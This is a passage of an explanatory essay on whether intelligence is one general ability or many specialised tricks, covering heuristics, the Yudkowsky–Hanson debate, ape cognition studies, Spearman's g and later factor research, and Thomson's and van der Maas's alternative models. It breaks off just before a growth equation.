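The result shows that simple rules can work on cases outside the data they were fitted to. It does not show that they work in new situations in the working definition's sense, because a city missing from the first half of the data is a new example of a familiar kind. Chollet would call this local generalisation.

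### Old tricks on new problems

Some tricks work on problems they did not develop to solve. Bats, birds and dragonflies catch prey by keeping the optical angle between themselves and the prey constant. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) report in *Homo Heuristicus* that dogs do the same when they catch a Frisbee. The animal doesn't need to know how fast the target is going, what it weighs or why it flies. The wolves from which dogs descend did not evolve to catch plastic discs, but a disc moves enough like prey for the trick to work.

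A trick may not carry over in this way. Another heuristic in the toolbox is to choose the option you recognise when you recognise only one of two. This is sensible for judging which of two foreign cities is larger, since we tend to hear more about large ones. Collins, in *Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and the ABC Research Group’s Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart*, describes an attempt to use it on the stock market. Portfolios of German shares that people recognised did better than the market, whether those people were German or American, experts or not. Portfolios of American shares did well when Germans recognised the names, and worse when Americans did. Even the successes may have been luck, as the researchers acknowledged, because they ran the test only once, while the market was rising.

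A trick can therefore help in a new situation if the situation shares the feature the trick depends on. The same features turn up in many places, so a trick can work in many new situations. But a system that relied entirely on new problems happening to resemble old ones would not be very intelligent.

### Recombination

A person can also combine old tricks in a new way. Suppose a woman drops a steel ring of keys through a drain grating. She knows how to tie a knot, how to lower something on a string and how to pick up steel with a magnet. Nobody taught her to get keys out of a drain, but she can tie a magnet to a string, lower it and pull up the keys. The order matters, because lowering the string before tying on the magnet achieves nothing.

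Someone who has 20 tricks and can use them in ordered chains of one to three, with repeats allowed, has 8,420 possible procedures (20 chains of one trick, 20² = 400 of two and 20³ = 8,000 of three). Chains of up to five would give more than three million. So a small collection of tricks can contain solutions to a very large number of problems that nobody had in mind when they supplied the tricks.

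Most of the chains will be useless, though, and some will be impossible to carry out. The person also has to find the right one. Trying all 8,420 at one a minute would take about 140 hours, and the keys may have washed away by then.

The search is shorter if she can tell after each step whether it helped. A three-step solution then takes at most 60 tries, 20 at each step, instead of up to 8,000 complete chains. The search also shrinks if the sight of the drain brings only three promising tricks to mind at each step, which leaves 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 chains of up to three tricks to consider. Nearly all the difficulty lies in this narrowing down, so anyone who thinks intelligence is many mechanisms has to explain how a collection of tricks narrows the search.

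The tricks also have to fit together. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a post on GreaterWrong, describes minds with separate scores for social, spatial and scientific ability, and measures a mind's power by multiplying the three. A mind with scores of 100, 5 and 5 has a power of 2,500, and so does one with scores of 5, 100 and 5. If their methods interfere with each other, combining the two minds may produce scores of 21, 21 and 5, with a power of only 2,205. These numbers are invented, but people often run into the same problem when they try to make two computer programs work together.

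### What separates people from chimpanzees

Yudkowsky bases his argument for something more general on what people can do and other animals cannot. A bee builds hives by instinct and a beaver builds dams. *General intelligence* points out that a person can look at both and imagine an enormous dam with a honeycomb structure inside. People also prove theorems and send probes to Mars. None of our ancestors had more children because they were good at these things, so natural selection cannot have given us a separate mechanism for each. Yet humans are the only species that does any of these things, and we do all of them. The natural explanation is that these tasks have something in common that people are better at than chimpanzees.

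We may find this hard to believe because what the tasks have in common is hidden. Sailing a ship and working in a smithy both require a person to correct movements while making them, and to break a long task into smaller ones. Someone who knows a little about the brain can see this, but to an ancient Greek the two would have looked like entirely different skills. *General intelligence* suggests that other tasks probably also share more than we can see, since we do not yet fully understand how people do them.

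Yudkowsky also says that the human and chimpanzee lines separated about five million years ago, which he thinks left too little time for evolution to add much complex machinery. He adds that chimpanzees have almost all the same brain areas as people, though some of ours are larger. A few changes with very wide effects would fit these facts better than thousands of new tricks.

None of this requires a single essential quality. *General intelligence* describes the human advantage as some unknown set of new mental procedures, improvements to old ones and a bigger brain. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky guessed that researchers still needed about ten major insights to understand intelligence, and definitely more than one. He described the mind as several major systems working together, like a body with one large heart rather than a hundred little ones. His argument is a serious difficulty for the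 view that human intelligence consists only of narrow tricks, but he could be right even if no single quality produces effective behaviour everywhere.

Hanson thinks the pieces are much smaller and more numerous. When he and Yudkowsky first debated the subject, on a blog in 2008, he gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose team had demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968. Engelbart had some of the century's most important ideas about computers, and he wanted his team to use its tools to make better tools, but the team never became hugely productive. Hanson attributed this to a tool's need for thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones. The small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tool, he argued.

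Hanson made a similar argument about minds. He thought nobody could produce human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design, because a mind also needs a great deal of content. Yudkowsky asked whether this wasn't how a baby develops. Hanson replied that a baby's genes already direct its attention to certain patterns, and that adults then point out what matters and tell it many things.

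By 2011 Hanson was comparing intelligence to what makes New York a good city, which is thousands of little things rather than one. Yudkowsky preferred to compare it to a car, which moves because of its particular design and not because it has some mysterious "forwardness". These comparisons mostly restate the disagreement. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson says he thinks the key to intelligence is having many tools that are not fully general. Evidence of important differences in design between human and other primate brains would change his mind, he says.

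Content alone cannot explain the gap between people and chimpanzees. As Yudkowsky pointed out, chimpanzees know things that most people do not, such as how to fish ants out of a nest with a stick. But this knowledge does not put them ahead of us in any science. Hanson needs to explain why humans accumulated so much more knowledge, and he attributes it to culture.

### Learning from other people

Hanson sets out the argument in *Debating Yudkowsky*, his summary of the 2011 debate. Chimpanzees learn from one another to some extent, but language let people pass on knowledge more precisely. People also had more use for what they learned, because their hands were free and they lived in a wider range of places. He thinks culture brings only small benefits until it passes a threshold, after which it grows quickly.

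A modest difference in how much the young learn could greatly change how many tricks a species has. Suppose each generation invents ten tricks and learns half of what its parents knew. The collection will level off at 20 tricks, because at that size the species forgets ten per generation and invents ten. If the young learn 90 per cent, the collection grows to 100 tricks. If they learn 99 per cent, it grows to 1,000, fifty times as many as in the first case, although the species is no more inventive.

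This weakens the argument from Mars probes and theorems. Our species does both, but no individual does either without mathematics, writing and centuries of other people's work. When the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861, they tried to live on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate. They did not prepare it as the Yandruwandha did, and both died. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses their story to argue that people survive in so many environments largely because of what their societies have learned.

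We may also overestimate how much we can do alone. Henrich (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart*, cites research in which Chinese and American participants thought they understood something better merely because someone else in their group understood it.

But even with culture, people still need general mechanisms. A child who can learn almost any skill by watching and listening has an ability that works across a wide range of situations. Somebody also had to discover each trick before others could copy it. In Hanson's account, the general part of human intelligence is smaller than in Yudkowsky's, and it lies more in learning from others than in solving problems alone.

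In 2007, Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as its container moved, judging which of two amounts was larger and using a stick to reach something. Others were social, such as copying a solution, following someone's gaze and working out what another person was trying to do.

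| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 105 | 106 | 32 |
| Physical tasks, correct | about 68% | about 68% | about 59% |
| Social tasks, correct | about 74% | about 33 to 36% | about 33 to 36% |

Children of this age did better than chimpanzees only in the social tasks. If the difference were just more general intelligence, they should have done better in both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from others, which let them acquire their other skills from their culture.

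The experiment has weaknesses as a test of general ability. The social partner was always a human, which probably helped the children. The children had also spent more than two years among people who talked to them and showed them things, so their social lead may be partly due to culture. Human adults would easily beat chimpanzees at physical problems, and the experiment does not show whether that later advantage comes from years of social learning or from a general ability that matures slowly. But the results make it less likely that humans differ from other apes only by having more of one quality from the start.

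### General ability in other animals

A post on The New Atlantis discusses an essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who challenges anyone to rank the intelligence of animals as different as an octopus, a gorilla, a parrot and a horse, and says there is no evidence that such an order exists. The post adds that dogs read human tone of voice and gesture in ways that chimpanzees cannot, while crows use tools and dogs do not.

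These examples show that a species can lead in one ability and trail in another, but abilities may still tend to go together. Simon Reader and colleagues (2011) searched some 4,000 articles on primate behaviour for reports of innovation, learning from others, tool use and getting at hidden food. Across 62 species, these tended to rise and fall together. In an analysis that also included diet and group size, one statistical dimension accounted for 47 per cent of the variance. That dimension leaves more than half of the variance unexplained, and it could not be used to compare an octopus with primates.

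Comparing species does not show whether individuals within a species differ in the same way. Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed both kinds of evidence in *The Evolution of General Intelligence* (2017). They found results consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but warned that researchers still had to show that a general factor in animals' scores reflects an ability to reason and learn. Such a factor could also appear because some animals are bolder or hungrier than others and so try harder at every task.

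Later work found that performance on different cognitive tasks is weakly correlated within species. Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues (2020) combined studies of many animals and calculated an average correlation of 0.18, compared with the 0.45 to 0.50 that Gignac and Szodorai give for people. Herrmann and Josep Call (2012) looked for chimpanzees that did consistently well and found clusters of abilities rather than a single general one.

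Burkart and colleagues suggest an account of the mind that draws on both views. Some specialised skills develop automatically and have fixed content, as when a newly hatched bird follows the first moving thing it sees. Others become specialised through learning. An adult reads as quickly and easily as if she had an inborn mechanism for it, but she had to learn to read using more general abilities. If they are right, finding many specialised mechanisms in an adult does not show that each evolved separately. It also does not show that a single general ability built the learned ones, since attention, memory and imitation may all have contributed.

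### Whether the selector is the essence

Someone who accepts all this could still argue that something has to choose among the tricks, and that whatever does so in every situation might be the single essential quality of intelligence. A comment on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* similarly suggests that the nearest thing to a general intelligence module might be a "skill acquisition module", which would not be intelligent by itself but would produce specialised modules for particular kinds of problem.

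A selector does not have to be intelligent itself. The weighted majority algorithm combines the yes-or-no predictions of several methods. Each method starts with one vote and loses half its remaining vote whenever it is wrong, and the algorithm chooses the answer with the larger total vote. If there are 20 methods and the best makes five mistakes, the algorithm will make at most 22, however long it runs. The same limit holds for predictions about weather, football or shares, although the algorithm contains no information about any of them.

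This voting rule is very general, but it is not a single essential quality, because what an agent can do also depends on the methods the rule selects from. Two agents could use the same rule and differ enormously in ability if one has 20 good methods and the other has 20 bad ones.

The rule also works only if each prediction can be checked quickly and all the methods are applied to the same question. Many real choices don't meet these conditions. The same discussion gives the example of planning an expedition like Columbus's, which means dividing time between seeking money from royalty, inspecting the ships and testing the crew. A specialist in each task could say how to do it well, but not how much time it deserves compared with the others.

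Part of the answer is that people learn which trick to use. Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto (2006) asked people to judge which of two companies was more creditworthy and told them each time whether they were right. For some participants, take-the-best gave the most correct answers, and for others a rule that weighed all the information did. With practice, people moved towards the rule that worked in their own situation. This shows that people can learn to select a rule in a task with constant feedback, but it is weaker evidence about how they choose in the first minutes of a wholly new kind of situation.

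Selection may also happen in many places. Minsky illustrates this in *The Society of Mind* with a well-known finding about children. If you pour water from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one, most five-year-olds say there is now more water, while older children say the amount is the same. Minsky suggests that the older child has learned a new way to manage judgements she could already make. The water looks like more because it is taller, and like less because it is thinner. These two judgements conflict and cancel out, so she relies on a third, that nobody added any water. She has gained a selector that deals only with amounts, and she will need others to decide whom to trust or when to give up on a puzzle. Minsky's explanation is a theory, not an experimental result, but it describes how a mind could improve its choices without a central chooser.

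Sometimes a person doesn't need to choose between tricks, because what they know has already ruled many of them out. The rule of picking the name you recognise applies only when you recognise exactly one, and take-the-best is useless to someone who knows no cues. Some tricks must be selected without using another trick, because if every choice required one, no one would ever get started.

These replies show that the selector need not be one thing, but it still could be. People use some of the same brain networks to control many different tasks, and planning an expedition seems to require holding several considerations in mind at once, whatever they are about. If many selectors depend on one limited resource, such as attention or short-term memory, people with more of it should be better at most things, and those who score well on one test should tend to score well on very different ones.

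## Correlations between people's test scores

People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, even when the tests are very different. Researchers have found this for more than a century, and it is the best evidence for a single general ability.

### Spearman's discovery

Charles Spearman, an English psychologist, wanted to know whether intelligent people have sharper senses. For his 1904 paper *General intelligence*, he tested children at a village school in Berkshire and boys at a preparatory school for Harrow. He plucked a stretched wire to sound two notes and found the smallest difference in pitch at which each child could pick the higher note about eight times in ten. He compared the preparatory school boys' results with their places in four school subjects, adjusted for age, and with a ranking of their musical ability.

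| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All 15 correlations are positive. Classics has the highest correlations with almost everything, and music and pitch have the lowest. Spearman explained this by proposing that each activity depends partly on a factor common to them all and partly on something of its own. If he was right, the correlation between two activities should equal the product of their correlations with the common factor. A modern calculation puts the correlation with that factor at 0.96 for classics and 0.65 for music. The product is 0.62, and Spearman observed a correlation of 0.63 between the two.

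Spearman knew that measurement errors make correlations look weaker than they are, and he tested a correction using target shooting. A man and a woman aimed at the same series of numbered bands, and the numbers they hit correlated at only 0.52. The man's rounds correlated with one another at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36. Spearman divided 0.52 by the square root of 0.74 × 0.36 and got 1.00, which was correct because both had aimed at the same bands.

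When he applied the same correction to the children's results, he concluded that general intelligence and a general ability to tell sensations apart coincide almost perfectly. He was too confident, because two of his corrected correlations came out at 1.01 and 1.04, when a true correlation cannot exceed 1, and his results for pitch at the preparatory school relied mainly on 22 boys. He was more careful about what the children had in common, which he called a "fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", leaving open whether it is one thing or several.

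### How one dimension comes out of many scores

Suppose many people take four tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. We rescale the scores so that each test has a variance (a measure of how widely scores are spread) of 1, which makes the total variance of the four tests 4.

Next we add up each person's four scores. The variance of these sums is the total of the four variances plus twice the correlation for each of the six pairs, or 4 + 2 × 6 × 0.5 = 10. A sum of four scores varies more than one score does, so we multiply each score by a half, which makes the squares of the four weights add up to 1. This reduces the variance from 10 to 2.5. No other weights whose squares add up to 1 would give a larger variance, so this weighted sum is the first dimension. It accounts for 2.5 ÷ 4, or 62.5 per cent, of the total variance. The other three dimensions account for 12.5 per cent each.

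If the four tests were unrelated, the sums would have a variance of 4, which the weights would reduce to 1. Every dimension would then account for 25 per cent of the total variance. The 62.5 per cent is therefore impressive relative to a baseline of 25 per cent rather than zero.

A sum of scores somewhat overstates what the tests have in common, because it includes whatever is specific to each test. If each pair of tests correlated at 0.5, a single common factor that explained all the correlations would correlate with each test at about 0.71, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5, and would account for half the variance.

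The same calculation works on any set of tests. If all the correlations are positive, the first dimension will give every test a positive weight. So the discovery is that the correlations are positive, and the general factor follows from them by arithmetic.

### Carroll's hierarchy

Psychologists who looked for separate abilities kept finding positive correlations between test scores. Thurstone's tests of his seven abilities produced a strong general factor. J. P. Guilford proposed as many as 180 unrelated abilities, but other researchers reanalysed his data and found positive correlations there too.

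Spearman's original theory also failed. It explained scores on each test by a general factor and a factor specific to that test, but some tests correlate more closely than this allows. For example, people who do well on one spatial puzzle tend to do better on other spatial puzzles than their standing on the general factor would suggest.

In 1993 the American psychologist John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 data sets from earlier studies. He arranged abilities in three levels. Narrow skills, such as rotating a shape in the mind, are at the bottom. Broad abilities, such as short-term memory, visual processing and processing speed, are in the middle, and the general factor is at the top.

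Raymond Cattell had earlier proposed two of the broad abilities. Fluid reasoning is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallised ability is the knowledge a person has built up. Cattell's student John Horn extended the list, and other psychologists later merged their scheme with Carroll's into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Bryan (2020) calls it the most widely used model and reports that researchers now identify upwards of 17 broad abilities.

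Carroll and Horn, whose names are both in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, disagreed about whether there is a general ability. Carroll thought the evidence for one was overwhelming, while Horn never accepted one and regarded the general factor as a mixture of distinct abilities. If Horn was right, we might expect different sets of tests to produce different general factors.

### The same factor from different tests

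In *Just one g*, Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) tested whether different sets of tests, called batteries, yield the same general factor. Over a week of assessments, 436 adults, most of them twins raised apart or relatives of such twins, took three batteries. The 42 tests ranged from mental arithmetic and proverbs to imagining folded paper and thinking of new uses for an object. Different psychologists had designed the batteries with different ideas about intelligence. One battery had no clear group of spatial tests, and another had no clear group of verbal ones. The researchers extracted a general factor from each battery separately, and the three factors correlated with one another at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

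Johnson, Jan te Nijenhuis and Thomas Bouchard repeated the comparison in *Still just 1 g* (2008) with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries, which included many tests of perception and dexterity. The correlations were at least 0.95, except those involving the battery that had only four, very similar reasoning tasks, which were as low as 0.77. In *Are the General Factors From Different Child And Adolescent Intelligence Tests the Same?* (2013), Floyd, Reynolds and colleagues found correlations above 0.95 in three comparisons among children, and 0.89 and 0.92 in two others. They had predicted that all five would be above 0.95.

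Part of this agreement would arise even if individual tests correlated only weakly. Suppose two batteries have ten tests each, with no test in common, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.3. People's total scores on the two batteries will still correlate at 0.81, because influences specific to single tests tend to cancel out in the totals. Johnson and colleagues make a related point that when earlier studies extracted general factors from the same tests by different methods, the near-perfect agreement between those factors was a mathematical consequence of the tests' positive correlations.

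Their own result is more informative because they used different tests, so the general factor from one battery might not have matched the factor from another. The match answers the objection that the general factor is an accident of the tests chosen, at least for large and varied batteries. But two batteries could agree because both measure one ability or because both measure much the same mixture of abilities, so the result does not prove Horn wrong.

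### Predicting success at school and work

Defenders of g such as Jensen and the psychologist Linda Gottfredson also argue that it predicts how well people do outside of tests. Gottfredson thinks this is because g helps people deal with the complexity of work and everyday life.

Scores on mental tests correlate strongly with school achievement. Ian Deary and colleagues (2007) followed more than 70,000 English children and found that a general factor from mental tests at age 11 correlated at 0.81 with a general factor from national examinations at 16. Scott Barry Kaufman and colleagues (2012) compared the general factors of ability tests and achievement tests in two large American samples and found that they were closely related but not identical, with an average correlation of 0.83.

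Intelligence test scores correlate less strongly with job performance than psychologists used to think. For many years the standard estimate was a correlation of 0.51, which Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published in 1998. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues cut it to 0.31. They explain the revision in Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*.

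| Estimate | Correlation with job performance | Share of variance in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter, 1998 | 0.51 | 26% |
| Sackett and colleagues, 2022 | 0.31 | 10% |
| Studies from this century only, 2023 | 0.22 | 5% |

If a firm hires only people with high test scores, its employees' scores will be close together. The correlation between their scores and their job performance may then be low, even if the test would have predicted performance well among the original applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. They had estimated the size of the adjustment from studies of job applicants and applied it to every study. But about 80 per cent of the studies tested people who already had the job, and employers had seldom used the test in question to choose them. Their scores were not much closer together than those of applicants, so the adjustment was far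 too large.

The estimate of 0.22 comes from *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), in which Sackett and other colleagues combined 153 samples totalling 40,740 people. They suggest that the link may have weakened because fewer people now work in manufacturing and more work in teams, where performance includes getting on with others.

*Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* disputes the revision, defending the adjustment for existing employees and denying that the link is much weaker than earlier reports claimed. But Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates and general mental ability*, find that earlier estimates were also too high because researchers had used national figures for the spread of scores instead of figures for recent local applicants. The raw correlations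 have fallen as well, from 0.28 in Schmidt and Hunter's data to 0.16 in the newer studies, so the disputed adjustments can't explain the whole decline.

A correlation of 0.22 or 0.31 can still help an employer choosing among hundreds of inexperienced applicants. Sackett and colleagues also say that cognitive ability remains the best available predictor of success in long and expensive training, but add that nobody has yet rechecked those estimates for the same error. Measures designed for a particular job now predict overall job performance better than cognitive ability does. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, have the highest correlation, at 0.42.

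Most earlier research found that narrower abilities added little to g as predictors of job performance. *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* suggests that this may be because researchers had mostly tested the narrow abilities closest to g.

### A dimension and a cause

The letter g can stand for the statistical dimension or for a common cause behind it. Spearman believed in both. According to Science News' *Essence of g*, he thought g tapped "mental energy", but he had difficulty saying exactly what that was.

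The evidence so far strongly supports statistical g, but does not require a causal g. People differ along one large dimension, varied test batteries yield the same dimension, and a person's place on it helps predict how well they will do at school and, less reliably, at work.

Social class shows why. People with more education tend to have higher incomes and more prestigious jobs. We could calculate a first dimension from these three measures and call it social status. Two surveys with different questions would rank people in much the same order, and that order would help predict how well their children do at school. But people need not have a hidden quantity of status inside them that produces all three. Education helps people get better jobs, and better jobs pay more.

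Test scores might correlate for a similar reason, or because different tests draw on some of the same mental processes. A total score that predicts success need not measure a single property, since a total of ten separate abilities would also predict success in any job that needs several of them. Jensen's hypothesis that something in the nervous system causes the correlations is reasonable and consistent with them, but so are some competing hypotheses.

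### How much the general factor leaves out

Some broad abilities correlate much more strongly with the general factor, g, than others. In one of the batteries that Johnson and colleagues analysed, numerical reasoning correlated with g at 0.98 and memory at 0.50, so g accounted for 96 per cent of the variance in numerical reasoning but 25 per cent of the variance in memory. The correlation between memory and reasoning about figures was 0.26.

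Broad abilities also change differently with age. Fluid reasoning peaks at around 20 and then slowly declines, while knowledge and vocabulary hold steady or increase for much of adult life. A woman of 60 may have the same overall score as she had at 25 because her gains in knowledge and vocabulary offset her decline in fluid reasoning.

The correlations seem to be weaker among people with high scores. Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel reported in 1989 that the average correlation between subtests of the Wechsler intelligence tests was about 0.7 among people with IQs below 78, and fell steadily to about 0.4 among people with IQs above 122. In the example with four tests, this would reduce the first dimension's share of the variance from 77.5 per cent to 55 per cent. Spearman had noticed the same tendency in the 1920s. Some of it may be an artefact, because a test with too few hard questions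 cannot separate the best people from the good ones, which lowers correlations among high scorers. If the effect is real, one explanation is that a serious weakness in some widely needed process lowers performance on everything, while people without such a weakness differ in more specialised ways.

The rise in test scores over the twentieth century is a more serious difficulty. It is called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in many countries. Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek (2015) combined data from almost four million people in 31 countries and found an average gain of about 2.8 IQ points per decade. Fluid reasoning rose by about 4.1 points per decade and crystallised ability by about 2.1.

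The differences between single subtests are larger. Between 1947 and 2002, American children gained about 24 points on the Similarities subtest of the Wechsler scale, which asks what two things have in common. They gained about 4 points on Vocabulary and about 2 each on Arithmetic and Information. Yet Similarities, Vocabulary and Information all correlate strongly with the general factor, at around 0.8 in one Scottish sample of adults. If children had simply acquired more of one quality that all three depend on, their scores on the three should have risen by similar amounts.

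Flynn attributed the gains to changes in how people think. A child in 1900 who was asked what dogs and rabbits have in common might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. The answer that earns full credit on the test is that both are mammals. Modern schooling and work give people far more practice at classifying things in this way. Flynn compared subtests to the events of a decathlon, where athletes' results correlate across events even though performance in one event can improve without improving in the others.

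Jensen's side can reply that the gains were mostly in specific skills and not in g. The data are consistent with that, and the Flynn effect does not rule out that people of the same generation differ along one dimension. But the reply is a problem for anyone who thinks g is the single essential quality of intelligence, because it implies that children became much better at a kind of abstract reasoning without having more of the quality that supposedly produces it.

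### Gardner's multiple intelligences

Howard Gardner, a psychologist at Harvard, rejected the whole approach in his book *Frames of Mind* (1983). He proposed seven intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinaesthetic (skill in using the body), interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added an eighth, the ability to recognise and classify plants, animals and other things in nature.

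Gardner based his list on evidence other than correlations. He looked for abilities that brain damage can destroy or spare separately, that stand out in prodigies and in people who are otherwise severely impaired, and that have their own course of development and a plausible evolutionary history. For example, someone who loses her speech after a stroke may still be able to find her way home. These criteria give sensible reasons to think abilities have at least partly separate mechanisms.

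They are not good reasons to think that the abilities are unrelated across people. Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon (2006) gave 200 adults two tests for each of the eight intelligences. The linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal tests all correlated substantially with a general factor. The musical, bodily and intrapersonal tests generally correlated less with it. In Spearman's table, music is likewise below every school subject but still well above zero.

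Gardner replied that such tests are unfair to his theory because they measure most of the intelligences through language and logic. A person might understand other people very well and still do badly on a written test about them. The complaint is reasonable, but his claim that the intelligences are independent will have little support until someone builds better tests and finds that the correlations disappear. Critics also say that musical and bodily skills are talents rather than intelligence, which is partly a disagreement about what the word "intelligence" means. Johnson and colleagues dropped a test of aesthetic judgement from their analysis because they judged it not directly relevant to cognitive ability. Decisions like this one determine which tests psychologists accept as cognitive, and the positive manifold is a finding about those tests.

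Gardner's claim that people have different profiles is better supported. Suppose that scores on two tests have the usual bell-shaped distribution and correlate at 0.5. About one in six of the people in the top tenth on one test will be below average on the other, compared with half if the tests were unrelated. So a school that judged children by a single score would be right about most of them but would still overlook a lot of talent.

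### Rational judgement

An intelligence test sets clear problems with correct answers. People taking it know that the next hour matters, and they usually try hard. Sackett and colleagues distinguish maximum performance at work, as when a soldier repairs a radio while an examiner watches, from typical performance over months. They expect cognitive ability to be more closely related to maximum performance. The working definition concerns situations in which people often have to notice for themselves that there is a problem. The situations must also be new, whereas a vocabulary test mostly measures what someone has already learned.

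Keith Stanovich, a Canadian psychologist, studies rational thinking, by which he means forming beliefs that fit the evidence and choosing actions that serve one's goals. This is a large part of what the working definition means by effective behaviour. In one experiment, he and Richard West told American students about a car that was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. Among students told the car was German, 78 per cent thought the United States should ban it, but only 51 per cent of those told it was American thought Germany should ban it. Students with higher scores on the SAT, which correlates strongly with intelligence tests, were about as biased as the rest.

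Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak later built a long test of rational thinking, with sections on probability, scientific reasoning, overconfidence and many other subjects. They published it in 2016 and reported that total scores correlated with cognitive ability at about 0.7. This correlation is high enough that Stanovich's early work on single biases may have made intelligence and rationality look more separate than they are. But it leaves about half of the variance in rational thinking scores unexplained, some of which will be measurement error.

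Stanovich thinks the remainder depends partly on knowledge, such as knowing how to use probabilities, and partly on habits, such as looking for evidence against one's own opinion. More intelligent people tend to avoid bias better when an experimenter tells them to set their opinions aside, but outside the laboratory they have to think of doing so themselves.

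## Models that produce a general factor without a general ability

Spearman thought test scores correlate because every test draws partly on one common factor. In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations can appear when there is no common factor. Psychologists have since found other ways this can happen, some of which lead to testable predictions.

### Thomson's sampling model

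Thomson supposed that the mind has a very large number of small, independent components, which he called bonds. Being strong in one bond does not make a person any more or less likely to be strong in another. Each test draws on a random selection of bonds, and two tests correlate because their selections overlap.

To work out how strongly two tests will correlate, suppose there are N independent bonds, and people's levels on each have a variance of 1. Someone's score on a test is the sum of her levels on the bonds it draws on. If test 1 draws on a share p₁ of the bonds and test 2 on a share p₂, scores on test 1 have a variance of p₁N and scores on test 2 have a variance of p₂N, because the variances of independent quantities add up.

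Test 2 selects its bonds without regard to test 1, so it will include about a share p₂ of the bonds that test 1 uses. The tests therefore have p₁p₂N bonds in common. Each of these adds 1 to the covariance, which measures how far two scores vary together. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances:

p₁p₂N ÷ √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

If there are 1,000 bonds and each test draws on half of them, any two tests share about 250 of their 500 bonds. Their correlation is therefore about 250 ÷ 500, or 0.5. Four such tests have the same correlations as the four tests in the earlier example, so the first dimension again accounts for 62.5 per cent of the variance.

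Hardly any of the bonds are general. A bond has a one in 16 chance of belonging to all four tests. With ten tests the chance is one in 1,024, so only about one of the 1,000 bonds would belong to all ten. Every pair of tests would still correlate at 0.5.

The formula also reproduces the pattern that led Spearman to his theory, because √(p₁p₂) is the product of √p₁ and √p₂. Each square root replaces an activity's correlation with the common factor, so classics (0.96) would draw on 92 per cent of the bonds and music (0.65) on 42 per cent.

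In this model the general factor corresponds to a person's total over all the bonds. A test that draws on half of them correlates with the total at √0.5, or about 0.71. People with a high total tend to do well on most tests, but the total is only a sum and doesn't cause anything. If each bond either works or doesn't, two people who each have 500 working bonds out of 1,000 have the same total but on average share only 250 working bonds.

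Real tests fall into groups, such as verbal and spatial tests, which purely random selection would not produce. The model can allow for these groups if similar tests share more bonds. Two spatial tests that each use 500 bonds and share 350 would correlate at 0.7.

*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) points out that Thomson's model can match a factor model's predicted correlations as closely as we like, so correlations cannot tell us which is right. It suggests looking at the scores people would get without random error. If one factor determined these scores, they would lie along a straight line when plotted, whereas thousands of bonds could put them anywhere. Real scores contain random error, which blurs the difference, so this is still only an idea for a test. *Measuring mental capacity* fits a modern version of Thomson's model to data and also finds it statistically indistinguishable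 from Spearman's, although the two imply radically different accounts of how the brain works.

### Objections to sampling

*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) summarises several objections to the sampling model raised by Jensen and Hans Eysenck, another defender of g. Under this model, very narrow tests should use few bonds and so correlate weakly with the general factor, but some correlate with it strongly. Repeating digits forwards and backwards seem to be nearly the same task but correlate only modestly, while visual search and memory search seem unrelated but consistently correlate highly.

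A supporter of Thomson can reply that a simple-looking test may use more of the mind than it seems to. But nobody knows how to count the bonds a test uses except by looking at its correlations. If we can always adjust the number of bonds to fit the correlations, the model is almost impossible to refute.

A more serious difficulty is that brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and leaves others intact. If each ability draws on bonds from all over the mind, losing some of them should make a person slightly worse at everything. Damage could destroy language alone if the bonds for language were close together in the brain, but then language would not draw on a random selection of bonds.

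### Abilities that help one another grow

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, which they introduce by comparing the mind to a lake. Suppose biologists measure the water quality and the number and variety of plants and animals in many lakes, and find that lakes that score well on one measure tend to score well on the others. The biologists could extract a general factor from these measurements even if no single ingredient made some lakes better than others. The measures could be correlated because the parts of a lake affect one another. For example, clean water lets plants grow, and the plants help keep the water clean.

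They call their model mutualism, after relationships between species that benefit both. In the model, a child's abilities start out undeveloped and uncorrelated, and each grows partly on its own and partly with help from the others. Better short-term memory helps a child to develop better strategies, for instance, and better strategies let her use her memory more efficiently. The growth equation for ability i is:

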